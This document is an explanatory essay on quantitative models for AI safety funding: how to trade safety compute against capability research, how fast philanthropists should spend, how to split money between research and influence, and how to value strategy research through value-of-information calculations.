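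Let F be capability, running from 0 to 1, and S the stock of safety knowledge. The monthly hazard is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term is the danger of operating models at a given capability, which mounts up with time. The second is the danger of each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. Safety knowledge scales both down, and adding 0.69 to S halves every later hazard. If s is safety's share of compute, S grows each month by:

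0.086 × [½ + ½ √(s/0.05)]

Half of the usual learning therefore needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns. At the usual 5 percent share, a month of research lowers all later hazard by about 8 percent. Nearly tripling that share speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

The figure of 0.086 for the productivity of safety research comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 percent if development goes at full speed and 40 percent under a stricter safety regime. Gan treats the stricter regime as a 12-month pause at the start and chooses the productivity that makes the pause lower the risk by that amount. The figure therefore depends on a forecaster's judgement. If the pause left a 50 percent risk instead, the fitted figure would be 0.060.

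Gan takes the size of society's sacrifice as given and looks for how to get the most safety from it. In the model, a regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. If customers give up compute at a constant rate, safety's share of compute rises to 14.8 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the laboratory does the extra safety work early, the chance falls to 51 percent. The best such plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Early work is more effective because the knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less while models are weaker and compute is scarcer.

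The main result is about whether capability research or customers should give up the compute. In the baseline, a unit taken from capability research cuts 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers, because slowing that research gives knowledge longer to build up before each new capability arrives. But taking compute from research also delays the finished system and its benefits to customers.

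That delay is a large loss if customers can use the compute that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff. Gan finds a break-even point at 63.5 percent of all compute. If customers could then use more than that, they are the better source of extra safety compute, and if they could use less, capability research should contribute too. Customers' share would rise to 95 percent if they could use all the freed compute and stay at 45 percent if they could use none.

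The break-even point depends heavily on a few assumptions.

| Change from the baseline | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services, not 11.5% | 106.5% |
| Extra compute loses value to customers more slowly | 43% |
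| Extra compute loses value to customers faster | 240% |

In the rows above 95 percent, drawing on capability research sacrifices less than drawing on customers, however much compute customers could use. In the two rows below 45 percent, drawing on customers sacrifices less, even if they could use none of what is freed. When safety research is very unproductive, a slowdown mostly prolongs the time spent near dangerous systems, because the extra months add little knowledge.

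Gan applies the rule to Anthropic, using accounts showing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. The baseline answer changes when capability research takes more than 64 percent, so Gan concludes that a laboratory like Anthropic should slow capability work to pay for safety. But the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so capability research's true share could be below 64 percent.

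All the risk figures rest on the assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff does. In one test where the danger continues, spending the same 11.5 percent at a constant rate still leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The model also includes only one laboratory, and it uses a deadline instead of modeling rivals who might respond.

In Gan's last exercise, the regulator chooses a constant plan before knowing how safety research works. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, this raises risk by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the best constant plan chosen with that knowledge. Where safety work does advance capabilities, the increase can reach 5.9 points at the baseline budget, even if customers can use all the freed compute. The increase is small in the ten cases partly because Gan has already fixed the size of the sacrifice. A planner who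 also had to choose that size would need to know how well safety research works, as Jones's planner does.

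## Dividing a budget between research and influence

Jones's planner and Gan's laboratory each spend on safety as a single good. A philanthropic funder can also spend money to try to influence the companies and governments that decide how AI is built, which matters because a safety method does little if developers ignore it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how much of its capital a funder should spend each year and how it should divide that money between research and influence.

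In this analysis, one funder controls all the philanthropic money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Research means whatever would help people make AGI a success if they had complete control over the system, including technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence can come from personal connections or legislation, for example.

### How the three stocks change

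Let M be the funder's money, R the stock of research and I the stock of influence. The funder spends x a year on research and y a year on influence:

dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^η × R^α − kR

dI/dt = c × y^η × I^α − kI

Unspent money grows at a rate r, which starts at 20 percent a year and falls towards 8.5 percent. The constants η, α and k have different values for research and influence.

| | Research | Influence |
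|---|---|---|
| η, returns to a year's spending | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| α, effect of the existing stock on new output | 0 | 0.3 |
| k, decay per year | 3% | 25% |
| c, output for given spending, compared with 2015 | Not used | 0.6 in 2022, falling towards 0.02 |

In Cook and Corlouer's model, doubling a year's spending produces 23 percent more new research, as under Karnofsky's rule of thumb, or 15 percent more new influence. The parameter α describes how the existing stock of research or influence affects how much more is produced. It is positive for influence because trust and reputation spread, which makes further influence easier to gain. Cook and Corlouer couldn't tell whether a larger stock of research helps or hinders new research, so they set α to zero there.

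In the model, influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies a funder influences may lose ground to others. Research has a half-life of 23 years, which may be too long. Cook guessed that between 1 and 30 percent of research on large language models would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Over 28 years, that implies a decay of 4 to 16 percent a year, but the appendix spreads the loss over 38 years, which gives a slower decay.

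The factor c represents competition from other groups that want to shape AI. Cook describes its lowest value, 0.02, as making influence 50 times as expensive as in 2015, but in the equation influence becomes far more expensive than that, because c multiplies y^0.2. If c halves, the funder has to spend 32 times as much (2^5) to gain the same influence, and if c falls 50-fold, the funder has to spend about 300 million times as much (50^5). Influence therefore becomes almost impossible to buy in the later decades.

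All these values are Cook's guesses. He writes that he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more", and that Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse them. Users can change about 40 inputs in the accompanying notebook.

### From preparedness to a chance of success

Preparedness, S, combines research and influence in a single number. Its formula is the CES function that other models use for labour and compute:

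S = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Cook sets γ, the weight on research, to 0.6. He sets ρ, which determines how easily one stock can replace the other, to 0.3. An S-shaped curve then turns preparedness into Q, the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. The user sets S₀ indirectly by entering the chance of success if AGI arrived this year. Cook chose 10 percent for that chance and 0.15 for l.

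Cook estimated that funders had spent $198 million on research since 2005 and $167 million on influence since 2015. The equations convert those sums into about 26 units of research and 7 of influence in 2022. A rough example starts from these figures and assumes that a funder has $4 billion and spends 12 percent of it in a year, half on research and half on influence.

| | Research | Influence | Preparedness | Chance of success |
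|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 26 | 7 | 16.3 | 10% |
| After a year with no spending | 25.2 | 5.5 | 14.8 | 8.1% |
| After a year with $240 million on each | 30.3 | 8.4 | 19.2 | 14.6% |

If AGI arrived at the end of that year, the $480 million would have raised the chance of success by 6.5 percentage points. More than half of the new influence only replaces influence that decayed.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so Cook and Corlouer average over possible dates. Their funder maximises:

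U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and d is a discount rate of 2 percent a year. Suppose AGI has a 25 percent chance of arriving 5 years from now, a 50 percent chance at 20 years and a 25 percent chance at 50, and the chances of success at those dates are 20, 40 and 60 percent. The overall chance of success is 40 percent, but U is 0.23 because later successes are discounted more.

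The discount accounts for other disasters that would make the work useless. It can also represent, imperfectly, the possibility that somebody else solves the problem first. At 2 percent a year, a success in 2100 counts for 21 percent as much as one in 2022. If the discount reflected only the risk of disaster, it would imply a 79 percent chance of a non-AI catastrophe before 2100, which one reader reasonably thought much too high. A lower rate would favour slower spending.

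### Finding the best schedule

The funder has to choose a whole path of spending over time. Optimal control, the mathematics for this problem, assigns each stock (money, research and influence) a value at every date. That value is how much one more unit of the stock at that date would add to U.

On the best spending path, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence, and a dollar saved all add the same amount to U. At a 20 percent interest rate, a dollar saved today becomes $1.20 next year, so the last dollar spent today should do as much good as the last $1.20 spent next year. If next year's $1.20 would do more good, the funder is spending too fast.

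The starting stocks are known, but the value of additional research and influence is known only at the end of the period, when it is zero. A computer therefore has to search for a path that fits both conditions. Cook and Corlouer warn that the search doesn't always find the best path. An S-shaped curve makes this failure more likely, because a plan to spend now and a plan to save for later can each be better than all similar plans.

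### How fast to spend

The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much higher U is than it would be if the funder spent a constant 4 percent a year.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
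| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5 to 6.5% (+2%) |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 15 percent might mean going from 27 to 31 percent. The easy, medium and hard cases assume that the chance of success today is 25, 10 and 4 percent, with a steepness of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. To reach a 50 percent chance, the funder needs about 5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

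Hard problems therefore call for the fastest spending when AGI is near and the slowest when it is far away. A funder with decades left can let its money grow before starting on a hard problem, but one with eight years doesn't have time to wait.

In every case, research and influence each get roughly half of the money. After 2030, influence spending drops more sharply, which Cook and Corlouer attribute to competition. They caution that different returns to either kind of spending could easily change the shares.

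They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year. For example, Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, and they assumed that at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion was meant for AI risk. The estimate depends partly on that assumption, since the spending rate would double if the true share were a twelfth.

The case for faster spending is weaker when the inputs are uncertain. In a later simulation, Cook drew nearly all of them from probability distributions. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These rates are still above 3 percent but far below 35 percent. He used few samples and fixed the split between research and influence at half and half.

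An older model gives much lower spending rates. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a funder spends only on research, and its rate peaks at 3 percent a year if the median arrival date for AGI is 2050. Even with a median ten years away, the rate is 5 percent. The main reason seems to be that this funder can spend leftover money on other good things once AGI has arrived safely, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder has no other use for it. An earlier draft of the older model also gave leftover money no value, and its funder spent far more, sometimes everything at once.

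Cook and Corlouer add a second model, in which the funder holds a single stock of capacity that grows, such as skills, trust and money. The funder can convert capacity into direct work that quickly loses its value, such as asking AI developers for favours. If the median arrival date is 2030, the funder should convert 5 to 10 percent of its capacity a year. If the median is later, it should convert at most about 3 percent a year for now. Conversion peaks after the most likely arrival date, because capacity is still growing faster than the odds of a later arrival are falling. One reader found this so counterintuitive that he wondered whether it refuted the model.

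### What a larger budget adds

Cook and Corlouer also varied the starting capital. The right-hand column, calculated from their results, gives the average effect of each extra million dollars compared with the row above.

| Starting capital | U, the discounted chance of success | Added by each extra million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 0.031 | |
| $40 million | 0.044 | 360 in a million |
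| $400 million | 0.092 | 133 in a million |
| $2 billion | 0.219 | 79 in a million |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 49 in a million |
| $6 billion | 0.386 | 35 in a million |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 8 in a million |

Each extra dollar adds less as the funder's capital grows, but returns fall more slowly than they would under a logarithmic curve. Going from $40 million to $400 million adds 5 percentage points, the next tenfold increase adds 22, and the one after that adds 35. This is because more money moves the funder from the flat start of the S-curve towards its steep middle. A richer funder also spends a larger share of its capital early, while a poorer one saves in the hope of reaching the steep part later.

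These returns are very high compared with other estimates. Raising the budget from $4 billion to $4.4 billion adds 1.5 percentage points, or about 375 basis points per billion dollars. The researchers in the survey that Clatterbuck described expected between 0.1 and 10 basis points per billion. Part of the gap arises because Cook and Corlouer ask users to leave out worlds where AGI is certain to go well or badly whatever anyone does. A user who gives the remaining worlds a 20 percent probability would divide the figure by five, which leaves 75 basis points, still above the survey's range. This adjustment doesn't affect the best schedule, but it is necessary when comparing the results with another cause.

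### Substitutability decides the split

Whether to buy research or influence depends mostly on ρ, which measures how easily one can substitute for the other. If ρ is 1, either stock can fully replace the other. If ρ is zero or below, preparedness is zero whenever either stock is zero. If ρ is very negative, preparedness depends almost entirely on the scarcer stock.

The table uses the rough starting stocks of 26 and 7 with four values of ρ. The last column gives the split of $480 million that raises preparedness fastest at the start, ignoring later decay.

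| | Worth of a unit of influence, in units of research | Research : influence |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 0.7 | 84 : 16 |
| Cook's choice (ρ = 0.3) | 1.7 | 62 : 38 |
| Poor substitutes (ρ close to 0) | 2.5 | 49 : 51 |
| Very poor substitutes (ρ = −10) | 1.2 million | Almost all influence |

The full model gives the same pattern. When research and influence are perfect substitutes, Cook and Corlouer find that nearly all spending should go to research, because it has the larger weight, decays more slowly and has gentler diminishing returns. When they are very poor substitutes, the funder should buy influence fast, because it already has far more research than it can use.

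Cook's choice of 0.3 doesn't quite match his reason for it. He regards AI safety as mainly a technical problem that people can't solve in practice without influencing AI developers. But with a value of 0.3, enough research can make up for having no influence. A funder with no influence would be as well prepared with about 90 units of research as with 26 units of research and 7 of influence. His stated view implies a value of zero or less, and therefore more spending on influence than in his main results.

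The value of ρ matters more than the exact weights. A funder who expects companies to adopt any good method unprompted should pay for research, while one who thinks unused methods are already accumulating should pay for influence. No one has measured ρ, and it may differ from one safety method to another.

Poor substitutability can also justify a bet on early AGI. If influence is hard to replace and either decays or gets expensive quickly, the funder may do best to spend heavily now, even with a median AGI date of 2050. But treating influence as a single stock ignores differences between projects. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that building a strong AI safety community in China is more valuable if AGI comes late, partly because it will take a long time. Cook's equation would cut that community's value by a quarter every year, the same rate it applies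 to a contact at a company.

### Serial and parallel research

For research, α describes how the existing stock affects new work. Cook and Corlouer call research parallelisable if α is positive, because past findings open up separate questions that more people can work on. They call it serial if α is negative, because progress comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve.

They tried −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The funder should spend faster at 0.5 than at 0, as they expected. It should also spend faster at −0.5, which they did not expect and left for later work.

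One possible reason is that varying α changes both the current price of research and how that price changes as the stock of research grows. With a stock of 26 units, $240 million buys about 26 new units in a year if α is 0.5, 5 if it is 0, and only 1 if it is −0.5. A cleaner test would hold today's price fixed and vary only how it changes later.

The labels are also misleading. In the idea production function, α corresponds to φ, the effect of past findings, and η corresponds to λ, the gain from adding researchers at the same time. If four projects each take 25 years however many people join them, η is close to zero, and α has little bearing on the case. In the model, a lower η, meaning steeper diminishing returns, makes slower spending optimal, so the odd result is not evidence that a funder should spend faster when research can't be sped up.

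### A late warning

Cook and Corlouer assume in their main results that AGI arrives without notice. They also consider a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend part of its remaining money. Spending 10 percent of that money over six months raises U by 36 percent, and spending 20 percent over a year raises it by 56 percent. They based the six months on a guess about how far behind the leader a less cautious laboratory might be.

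Surprisingly, the prospect of an alarm makes the funder spend more beforehand. This is partly because extra spending is assumed to add little research during the alarm period. The exponent on research spending drops to 0.05, so $1 million a year buys almost three quarters as much emergency research as $400 million a year. Existing research and influence, however, make emergency work more productive. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having the extra months and being well prepared for them, and little from having saved a large reserve.

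A critic found that this part of the model wrongly makes the value of money spent after the alarm depend on whether the user counts in millions or billions. Suppose the funder spends $800 million a year. In millions, 800^0.05 is 1.4 and 800^0.3 is 7.4, so emergency spending is much less productive than ordinary spending. In billions, 0.8^0.05 is 0.99 and 0.8^0.3 is 0.94, so emergency spending is slightly more productive.

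The authors replied that their main results don't include spending after an alarm, and that counting in millions avoids the reversal. In a future version, they would keep the ordinary exponent and multiply the result by a constant. Their reply defends the spending table but not the 36 and 56 percent figures, which depend on the faulty part.

### One funder or several

The same critic thought the approach was mostly right for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget, provided that AI developers and others don't react. He considered the model's numbers unreliable because of its mistakes. He also thought a donor with only part of the budget faces a different problem. Such a donor has to predict how other donors will respond, which requires a game theory model, and these models quickly become unmanageable as a modeller adds detail.

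For example, suppose one large funder always keeps the field's total spending at half research and half influence. If a small donor gives $10 million to influence, the large funder moves $5 million from influence to research. The field ends up with $5 million more for each, as if the small donor had split the gift evenly. Knowing the best split for the whole field therefore doesn't help this donor decide where to give.

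The authors replied that they had started with funding to prevent s-risks, outcomes involving suffering on a vast scale, where there is essentially one large funder. They conceded that work on existential risk fits the assumption less well, but still thought the fit close enough, because donors share a goal and AI companies probably don't cut their own safety work in response to the community's.

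Other readers doubted that funders should spend much faster. In the model, funders never run out of projects, and project quality declines gradually. But if funders already pay for everything that seems worthwhile, or if lavish spending would damage their reputation, the next dollar could be worthless or harmful. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge a shortage of projects that can absorb large sums, and of people to vet them. They expect early grants to ease the shortage, but their equations keep diminishing returns constant over time.

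They consider the model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out outside research. They argue that a little outside research wouldn't matter, while a lot would make the funder's choices irrelevant. But outside research can also make the funder's own contribution more valuable, because the S-curve is steepest in the middle. If outsiders raised the chance of success from 10 to 50 percent, the next unit of preparedness would add 2.8 times as much to that chance as before.

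### Inputs that 2026 has overtaken

Cook's $4 billion was his estimate of AI safety's share of $32.3 billion held by donors linked to effective altruism. More than half of that $32.3 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within three weeks of the article's publication. Applying the same share to the remaining money gives about $1.9 billion, which lowers U from 0.32 to a little under 0.22. The authors planned a follow-up assuming less money and earlier arrival dates.

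Spending has since grown sharply. Manifund expects funders to give $1.85 billion in 2026. That is 46 percent of Cook's $4 billion, which is above the highest rate in his table, but it would be only 12 percent of $15 billion. Whether donors are still spending too slowly therefore depends on how much capital they now hold, which can't be inferred from the 2022 figure. Much of the increase may also come from new donors, whereas in the model a funder's capital grows only through investment returns. Cook and Corlouer ran preliminary tests with a steady flow of new money and doubted that it would change their advice much.

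The arrival dates also need updating. The 2030 column assumed a median eight years away, which now means 2034. Ord's median of 2038 falls between the first two columns, and the expert panel's 2050 falls between the last two. Kokotajlo's 2030 is four years away, sooner than any case in the table. The fitted distributions also give almost no probability to the first year or two, which is harder to defend now.

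Two other inputs are out of date by amounts that are hard to quantify. Many more companies and governments now try to shape AI, so c is probably well below the 0.6 that Cook guessed for 2022, and influence spending in the equation is very sensitive to c. The model also treats safety research as separate from AI capabilities, although AI agents can already search for some training methods for a few dollars an hour. If such research keeps getting cheaper, that is a reason to save part of the research budget, but not to delay spending on influence, which will probably get more expensive.

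### Where strategy research would go

None of these results measures the value of strategy research, which produces knowledge rather than influence. The even split is between research and influence, not between technical research and strategy research.

The historical data don't cleanly separate research from influence. To estimate the starting stocks, Cook roughly sorted $243.5 million of Open Philanthropy's grants into $132 million for research and $111 million for influence. A study of what would stop an arms race has to be classed as one or the other, though neither equation describes it. The model would treat it either as research that adds to people's ability to make a system safe, or as influence that loses a quarter of its value each year and becomes more expensive as more lobbyists join in.

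In the second model, knowledge of priorities is part of the growing stock, along with skills, money and trust, but has no separate cost or return. A good strategic study might show that ρ is nearer to −10 than to 1, which would mean spending most of the budget on influence instead of research. The funder in the model has no reason to pay for that study, because it already knows ρ.

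## How strategy research can enter a model

Strategy research has no value in Cook and Corlouer's model. A modeller can add that value by treating strategy research as a separate problem with its own returns, as a multiplier on technical research, or as information that improves a later choice. The third approach uses value of information (how much better a decision should turn out because someone learned something first), which has a long literature, mostly in health economics. The first two are textbook economics that nobody seems to have applied to this question in print, although Dalton's unpublished comparison may have used one of them. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

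### A separate problem

Suppose that total technical effort T and total strategy effort S each lower existential risk with logarithmic returns:

risk reduction = k_T ln T + k_S ln S

One more unit of effort lowers the risk by k_T/T in technical research and by k_S/S in strategy research. A funder should move money between them until these are equal, which happens when:

S/T = k_S/k_T

If k_T is four times k_S, strategy research should get a fifth of all effort, whatever the budget. This share is of accumulated effort, so the best split of new funding can be very different. Suppose a field has put 900 researcher-years into technical research and 100 into strategy, and can now pay for 100 more. Strategy should have 220 of the resulting 1,100 researcher-years, so all 100 new ones should go to it.

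The best split of effort between technical and strategy research depends entirely on the ratio of their two constants, which nobody has measured. For a problem of unknown difficulty, k is the risk that a full solution would remove, divided by ln(b/a), where a and b are the lowest and highest possible difficulties. Suppose solving the technical problem would remove five percentage points of risk, and the possible difficulty of each problem spans three orders of magnitude. Strategy research should then get a sixth of the effort if solving strategy would remove one point, and half if it would remove five. Few people could say what "solving" strategy would consist of or how much risk it would remove.

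Moderate mistakes do little harm, though. If the right share for strategy is 20 percent, giving it 40 percent is equivalent to losing 9 percent of all effort, and giving it 1 percent is equivalent to losing 35 percent.

The form of the equation is harder to accept than any guess at its constants, because it implies that strategy research lowers the risk even if nobody acts on it. A study showing that deception is a greater danger than sycophancy does not reduce the risk until somebody works on deception.

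### A multiplier on technical research

A formula in which strategy research makes technical research more effective avoids this problem:

E = T × S^β

Effective effort E rises by β percent when strategy research S grows by 1 percent, and by 1 percent when technical research T does. With a fixed budget, each unit added to strategy comes out of technical research. The added unit raises E by a fraction β/S, and the lost unit lowers it by a fraction 1/T. E is highest when these are equal, at S = βT, so the best share of the budget for strategy is β/(1 + β).

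| β | Effect of doubling strategy research on effective effort | Best share for strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +4% | 5% |
| 0.1 | +7% | 9% |
| 0.25 | +19% | 20% |
| 0.5 | +41% | 33% |
| 1 | +100% | 50% |

Nobody has measured β either. McAleese counts roughly four technical researchers for each strategy researcher, which would be the right ratio if β were 0.25. The required β is lower if strategy research is defined more narrowly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a career guide to work on the largest strategic questions, probably only dozens of people do such research full time with a focus on AI. Taking "dozens" to mean 50, their ratio to 620 technical staff would be right if β were about 0.08.

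Under logarithmic returns, the multiplier and the separate problem give the same split, because ln(T × S^β) = ln T + β ln S. The exponent β takes the place of k_S/k_T, so a funder who finds the multiplier more realistic still has to guess the same ratio.

Taken literally, the multiplier also implies that without strategy research there is no progress at all. That isn't credible. Technical researchers always choose their topics by some view of what matters, even if they have never written it down, and some of those choices will be good. A more believable version gives the field a starting stock of strategic knowledge, s, which comes free from common sense and from other people's work:

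E = T × (S + s)^β

With a budget of 100 units and β at 0.25, the best amount to spend on strategy is 20 units when s is 0, 12 when s is 10, and zero when s is 25. With a budget of 1,000 units and s still at 25, the best amount is 180 units, or 18 percent of the budget. The same amount of free knowledge can therefore replace all paid strategy research in a small field but not in a large one.

Some people would put β much higher. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an essay from about 2022–23, estimates that the best projects in AI safety are more than 100 times as effective as the median one. If ten times as much strategy research moved everyone from a median project to one of the best, β would be 2 and strategy should get two thirds of the money. If the same increase raised effective effort by only 80 percent, β would be about 0.25. The essay gives no data for the factor of 100, and the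 best projects would probably fill up long before everyone had moved to them.

### Information before a choice

Using the multiplier means assuming that strategy research helps, without modelling how. A value-of-information calculation starts from a particular decision. The Future of Life Institute described a suitable one in its interview with Cotton-Barratt, which is whether to spend years making deep neural networks safe and transparent when AGI might arrive on a completely different architecture.

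Suppose a funder has 100 units of money and can spend it on two technical programmes, one for each architecture. Programme A has a 60 percent chance of being the relevant one, and programme B has a 40 percent chance. Spending 100 units on the relevant programme averts 10 percent of the existential risk, smaller sums avert proportionally less, and money spent on the other programme is wasted. A funder who doesn't know which programme is relevant should spend everything on A, which averts 6 percent of the risk on average.

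Now suppose a study costs 10 units and identifies the relevant programme 80 percent of the time. The funder spends the remaining 90 units on the programme the study identifies and averts 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 percent on average. The study is worth its cost even though it takes a tenth of the technical budget and averts nothing directly.

A study that is right with probability q averts 9q percent, so it must be right more than two-thirds of the time to beat choosing without it. If it is right 60 percent of the time or less, it would be useless even if it were free, because a finding for B would not outweigh the initial odds in favour of A.

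The general formula, as stated by Heath (2021), in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation*, compares the best choice after the study with the best choice now:

value of a study = E[best expected benefit, given the finding] − best expected benefit now

The first term averages over all the findings the study might produce. In the example it is 8 percent, so the study is worth 2 points before subtracting the resources it uses. The 10 units it uses would have averted another 0.8 points after the study, so the net gain is 1.2 points.

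Certainty about the relevant programme would let the funder avert 10 percent instead of 6, a gain of 4 points. *Value of Information* (2017) explains that this gain, the value of perfect information, is the most that any study can add. The funder should therefore never pay more than 40 units for a study, because even a perfect study at that price would leave only 60 units, enough to avert the original 6 percent.

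The same calculation can rank questions. For health research, *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) recommends calculating the value of removing uncertainty about one parameter at a time. A modeller could do this with Cook and Corlouer's equations. The parameter ρ, the substitutability of research and influence, would probably rank near the top.

### Hedging and funders who don't listen

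The study's value depends on what the funder would do without it and what the funder does with the finding. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time. Each figure is the average percentage of existential risk averted.

| | Without the study | With the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.00 | 7.20 | 1.20 |
| Square-root returns, with hedging | 7.21 | 7.86 | 0.65 |
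| Funder follows the finding 30% of the time | 6.00 | 5.94 | −0.06 |
| Funder abandons A only if at least 75% sure of B | 6.00 | 5.40 | −0.60 |
| Funder now splits the money evenly | 5.00 | 7.20 | 2.20 |
| The wrong programme raises the risk by up to 5% | 4.00 | 6.30 | 2.30 |

In the original example, every unit moved from A to B lowers the expected result, so hedging doesn't help. If each programme has square-root returns instead, the first units spent on B do a lot of good. The best plan without a study then gives A 69 percent of the money and B 31 percent, which averts 7.21 percent. A study still helps, but its net gain is only slightly more than half as large as in the original example, because the funder has already split the money in case A is the wrong choice. The accuracy needed to break even hardly changes, at about 68 percent, because diminishing returns also reduce the loss from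 giving up the 10 units.

If the funder ignores the finding and backs A anyway, the 10 units are wasted. If the funder follows the finding with probability u, the average result is 5.4 + 1.8u percent, so the study is worthwhile only if u is above one third.

One model puts such a probability into a calculation. Davis and Greig of Rethink Priorities, in *A model estimating the value of research influencing funders* (2023), value a report by multiplying four quantities:

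benefit = chance that the funder switches × money per year × gain per dollar × years of credit

The last term is how long the funder would have taken to switch without the report. In one of their global health examples, a report has a 90 percent chance of giving the funder a reason to switch. If it does, the funder has a 30 percent chance of switching, so the overall chance is 27 percent. The funder would switch from a programme that saves a year of healthy life for $1,000 to one that does so for $100. The report costs about $115,000, or about $50 per healthy year saved. The charities GiveWell recommends save a healthy year for $50 to $100, so the report competes well with direct giving.

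Davis and Greig assumed the 30 percent chance, which they call one of the hardest inputs to estimate. In the AI example, it falls just short of the one third the study needs. They also say their model works well only for research that estimates the cost-effectiveness of particular projects, and poorly for foundational questions such as which discount rate to use. Much of AI strategy consists of foundational questions.

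Funders also ignore weak findings more often than strong ones. In Heath's version of the formula, the chance that doctors adopt a treatment depends on how strong the evidence for it is after the study. This can make a study worthless. After a finding for B, the funder should be only 73 percent confident that B is the relevant programme. A funder who already favours A and needs 75 percent confidence to switch will back A whatever the study finds, even if the study is right 80 percent of the time.

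Heath also measures a study's gain relative to what people do now instead of the best they could do. When current practice is poor, this can give a study a higher value than the standard formula does. A funder who now splits the money evenly averts only 5 percent, so a study that persuades this funder to back one programme gains 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.2. Telling the funder to back A, without doing the study, would also achieve most of that extra gain.

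The last row of the table covers a programme that may increase the risk. If spending 100 units on the wrong programme raised the risk by 5 percent, choosing without the study would avert 4 percent of the risk on average, and the study would add 2.3 percentage points. Strategy research is therefore most valuable when nobody knows whether a kind of work helps or harms.

### Scale and delay

A study costs the same whether it guides a small budget or a large one. If the funder has 1,000 units, a study that costs 10 uses 1 percent of the budget. It then pays for itself if its accuracy is just above 60 percent. At 80 percent accuracy, it pays for itself even if the funder follows it only 3 percent of the time.

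*Prioritization when size matters* builds on this idea. It assumes that the amount a donor should give to an opportunity rises in proportion to v, its assessed benefit per dollar, so the total benefit is proportional to v². If further analysis is expected to move v up or down by a typical amount s, without changing its average, the expected total becomes v² + s², so the analysis is worth s². An opportunity with v = 3 and s = 1 scores 10. One with v = 2 and s = 3 scores 13, so it deserves investigation first even though its current v is lower. The formula overstates the value of very uncertain opportunities, because it counts the square of a negative assessment as a benefit, when the donor would give nothing. Correcting this lowers the second score from 13 to about 11.6.

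Studies also take time. *How should we prioritize cause prioritization* describes doing more work on priorities as choosing to act later. In the original example, the study is worth waiting for only if the delay reduces the value of the technical work by less than a sixth (6/7.2 = 0.83). The funder can avoid some of that loss by paying for A while the study runs and moving the rest of the money afterwards.

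### The 2019 argument from field maturity

Value of information arguments justify strategy research for individual decisions. In 2019, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argued more broadly that strategy research was the most valuable kind of existential risk research because the field was immature. They had a stake in this conclusion, since they were writing for Convergence, a new existential risk strategy organisation, partly to explain why it existed.

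They divide research into levels. Values research covers what to aim for, strategy research covers how best to reach a high-level goal, and tactics research covers how to carry out a given plan, such as how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI. Each level depends on answers from the one above.

Their 2019 argument assumes that the goal is settled. A community that might change its goal would waste much of its strategy research, but they consider existential risk reduction a stable enough goal. But 80,000 Hours still lists as open questions what a good future would look like and whether to focus on preventing bad outcomes at all. If the answers could change the goal, some strategy research is premature by their own reasoning.

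The next claim is that the field doesn't know how to reach its goal. Rozendal and colleagues describe strategic clarity as knowing who the relevant actors are, what actions are available, how the future might develop from them, which sequences of actions are good, how to rank those sequences, and that no important consideration is missing. The field clearly fell short of this in 2019. But nobody can be sure they have considered everything important, so every field fails this test to some degree. One reader asked whether they had found any domain that passed. A more useful test would be whether a plausible finding could change a decision.

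Strategy research is valuable only if it can reduce uncertainty at a reasonable cost, which is the third premise. Rozendal and colleagues cited earlier insights that changed the field's priorities, such as the realisation that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. One reader thought there were more such insights to find but doubted that this kind of research could still find them reliably. He expected useful strategic work to look more like executives debating in a meeting than like Newton discovering mechanics. Another pointed out that people are bad at predicting anything in these domains. Rozendal and colleagues admitted that it is hard to tell beforehand which projects will succeed, and advised donors to expect many failures and a few large successes.

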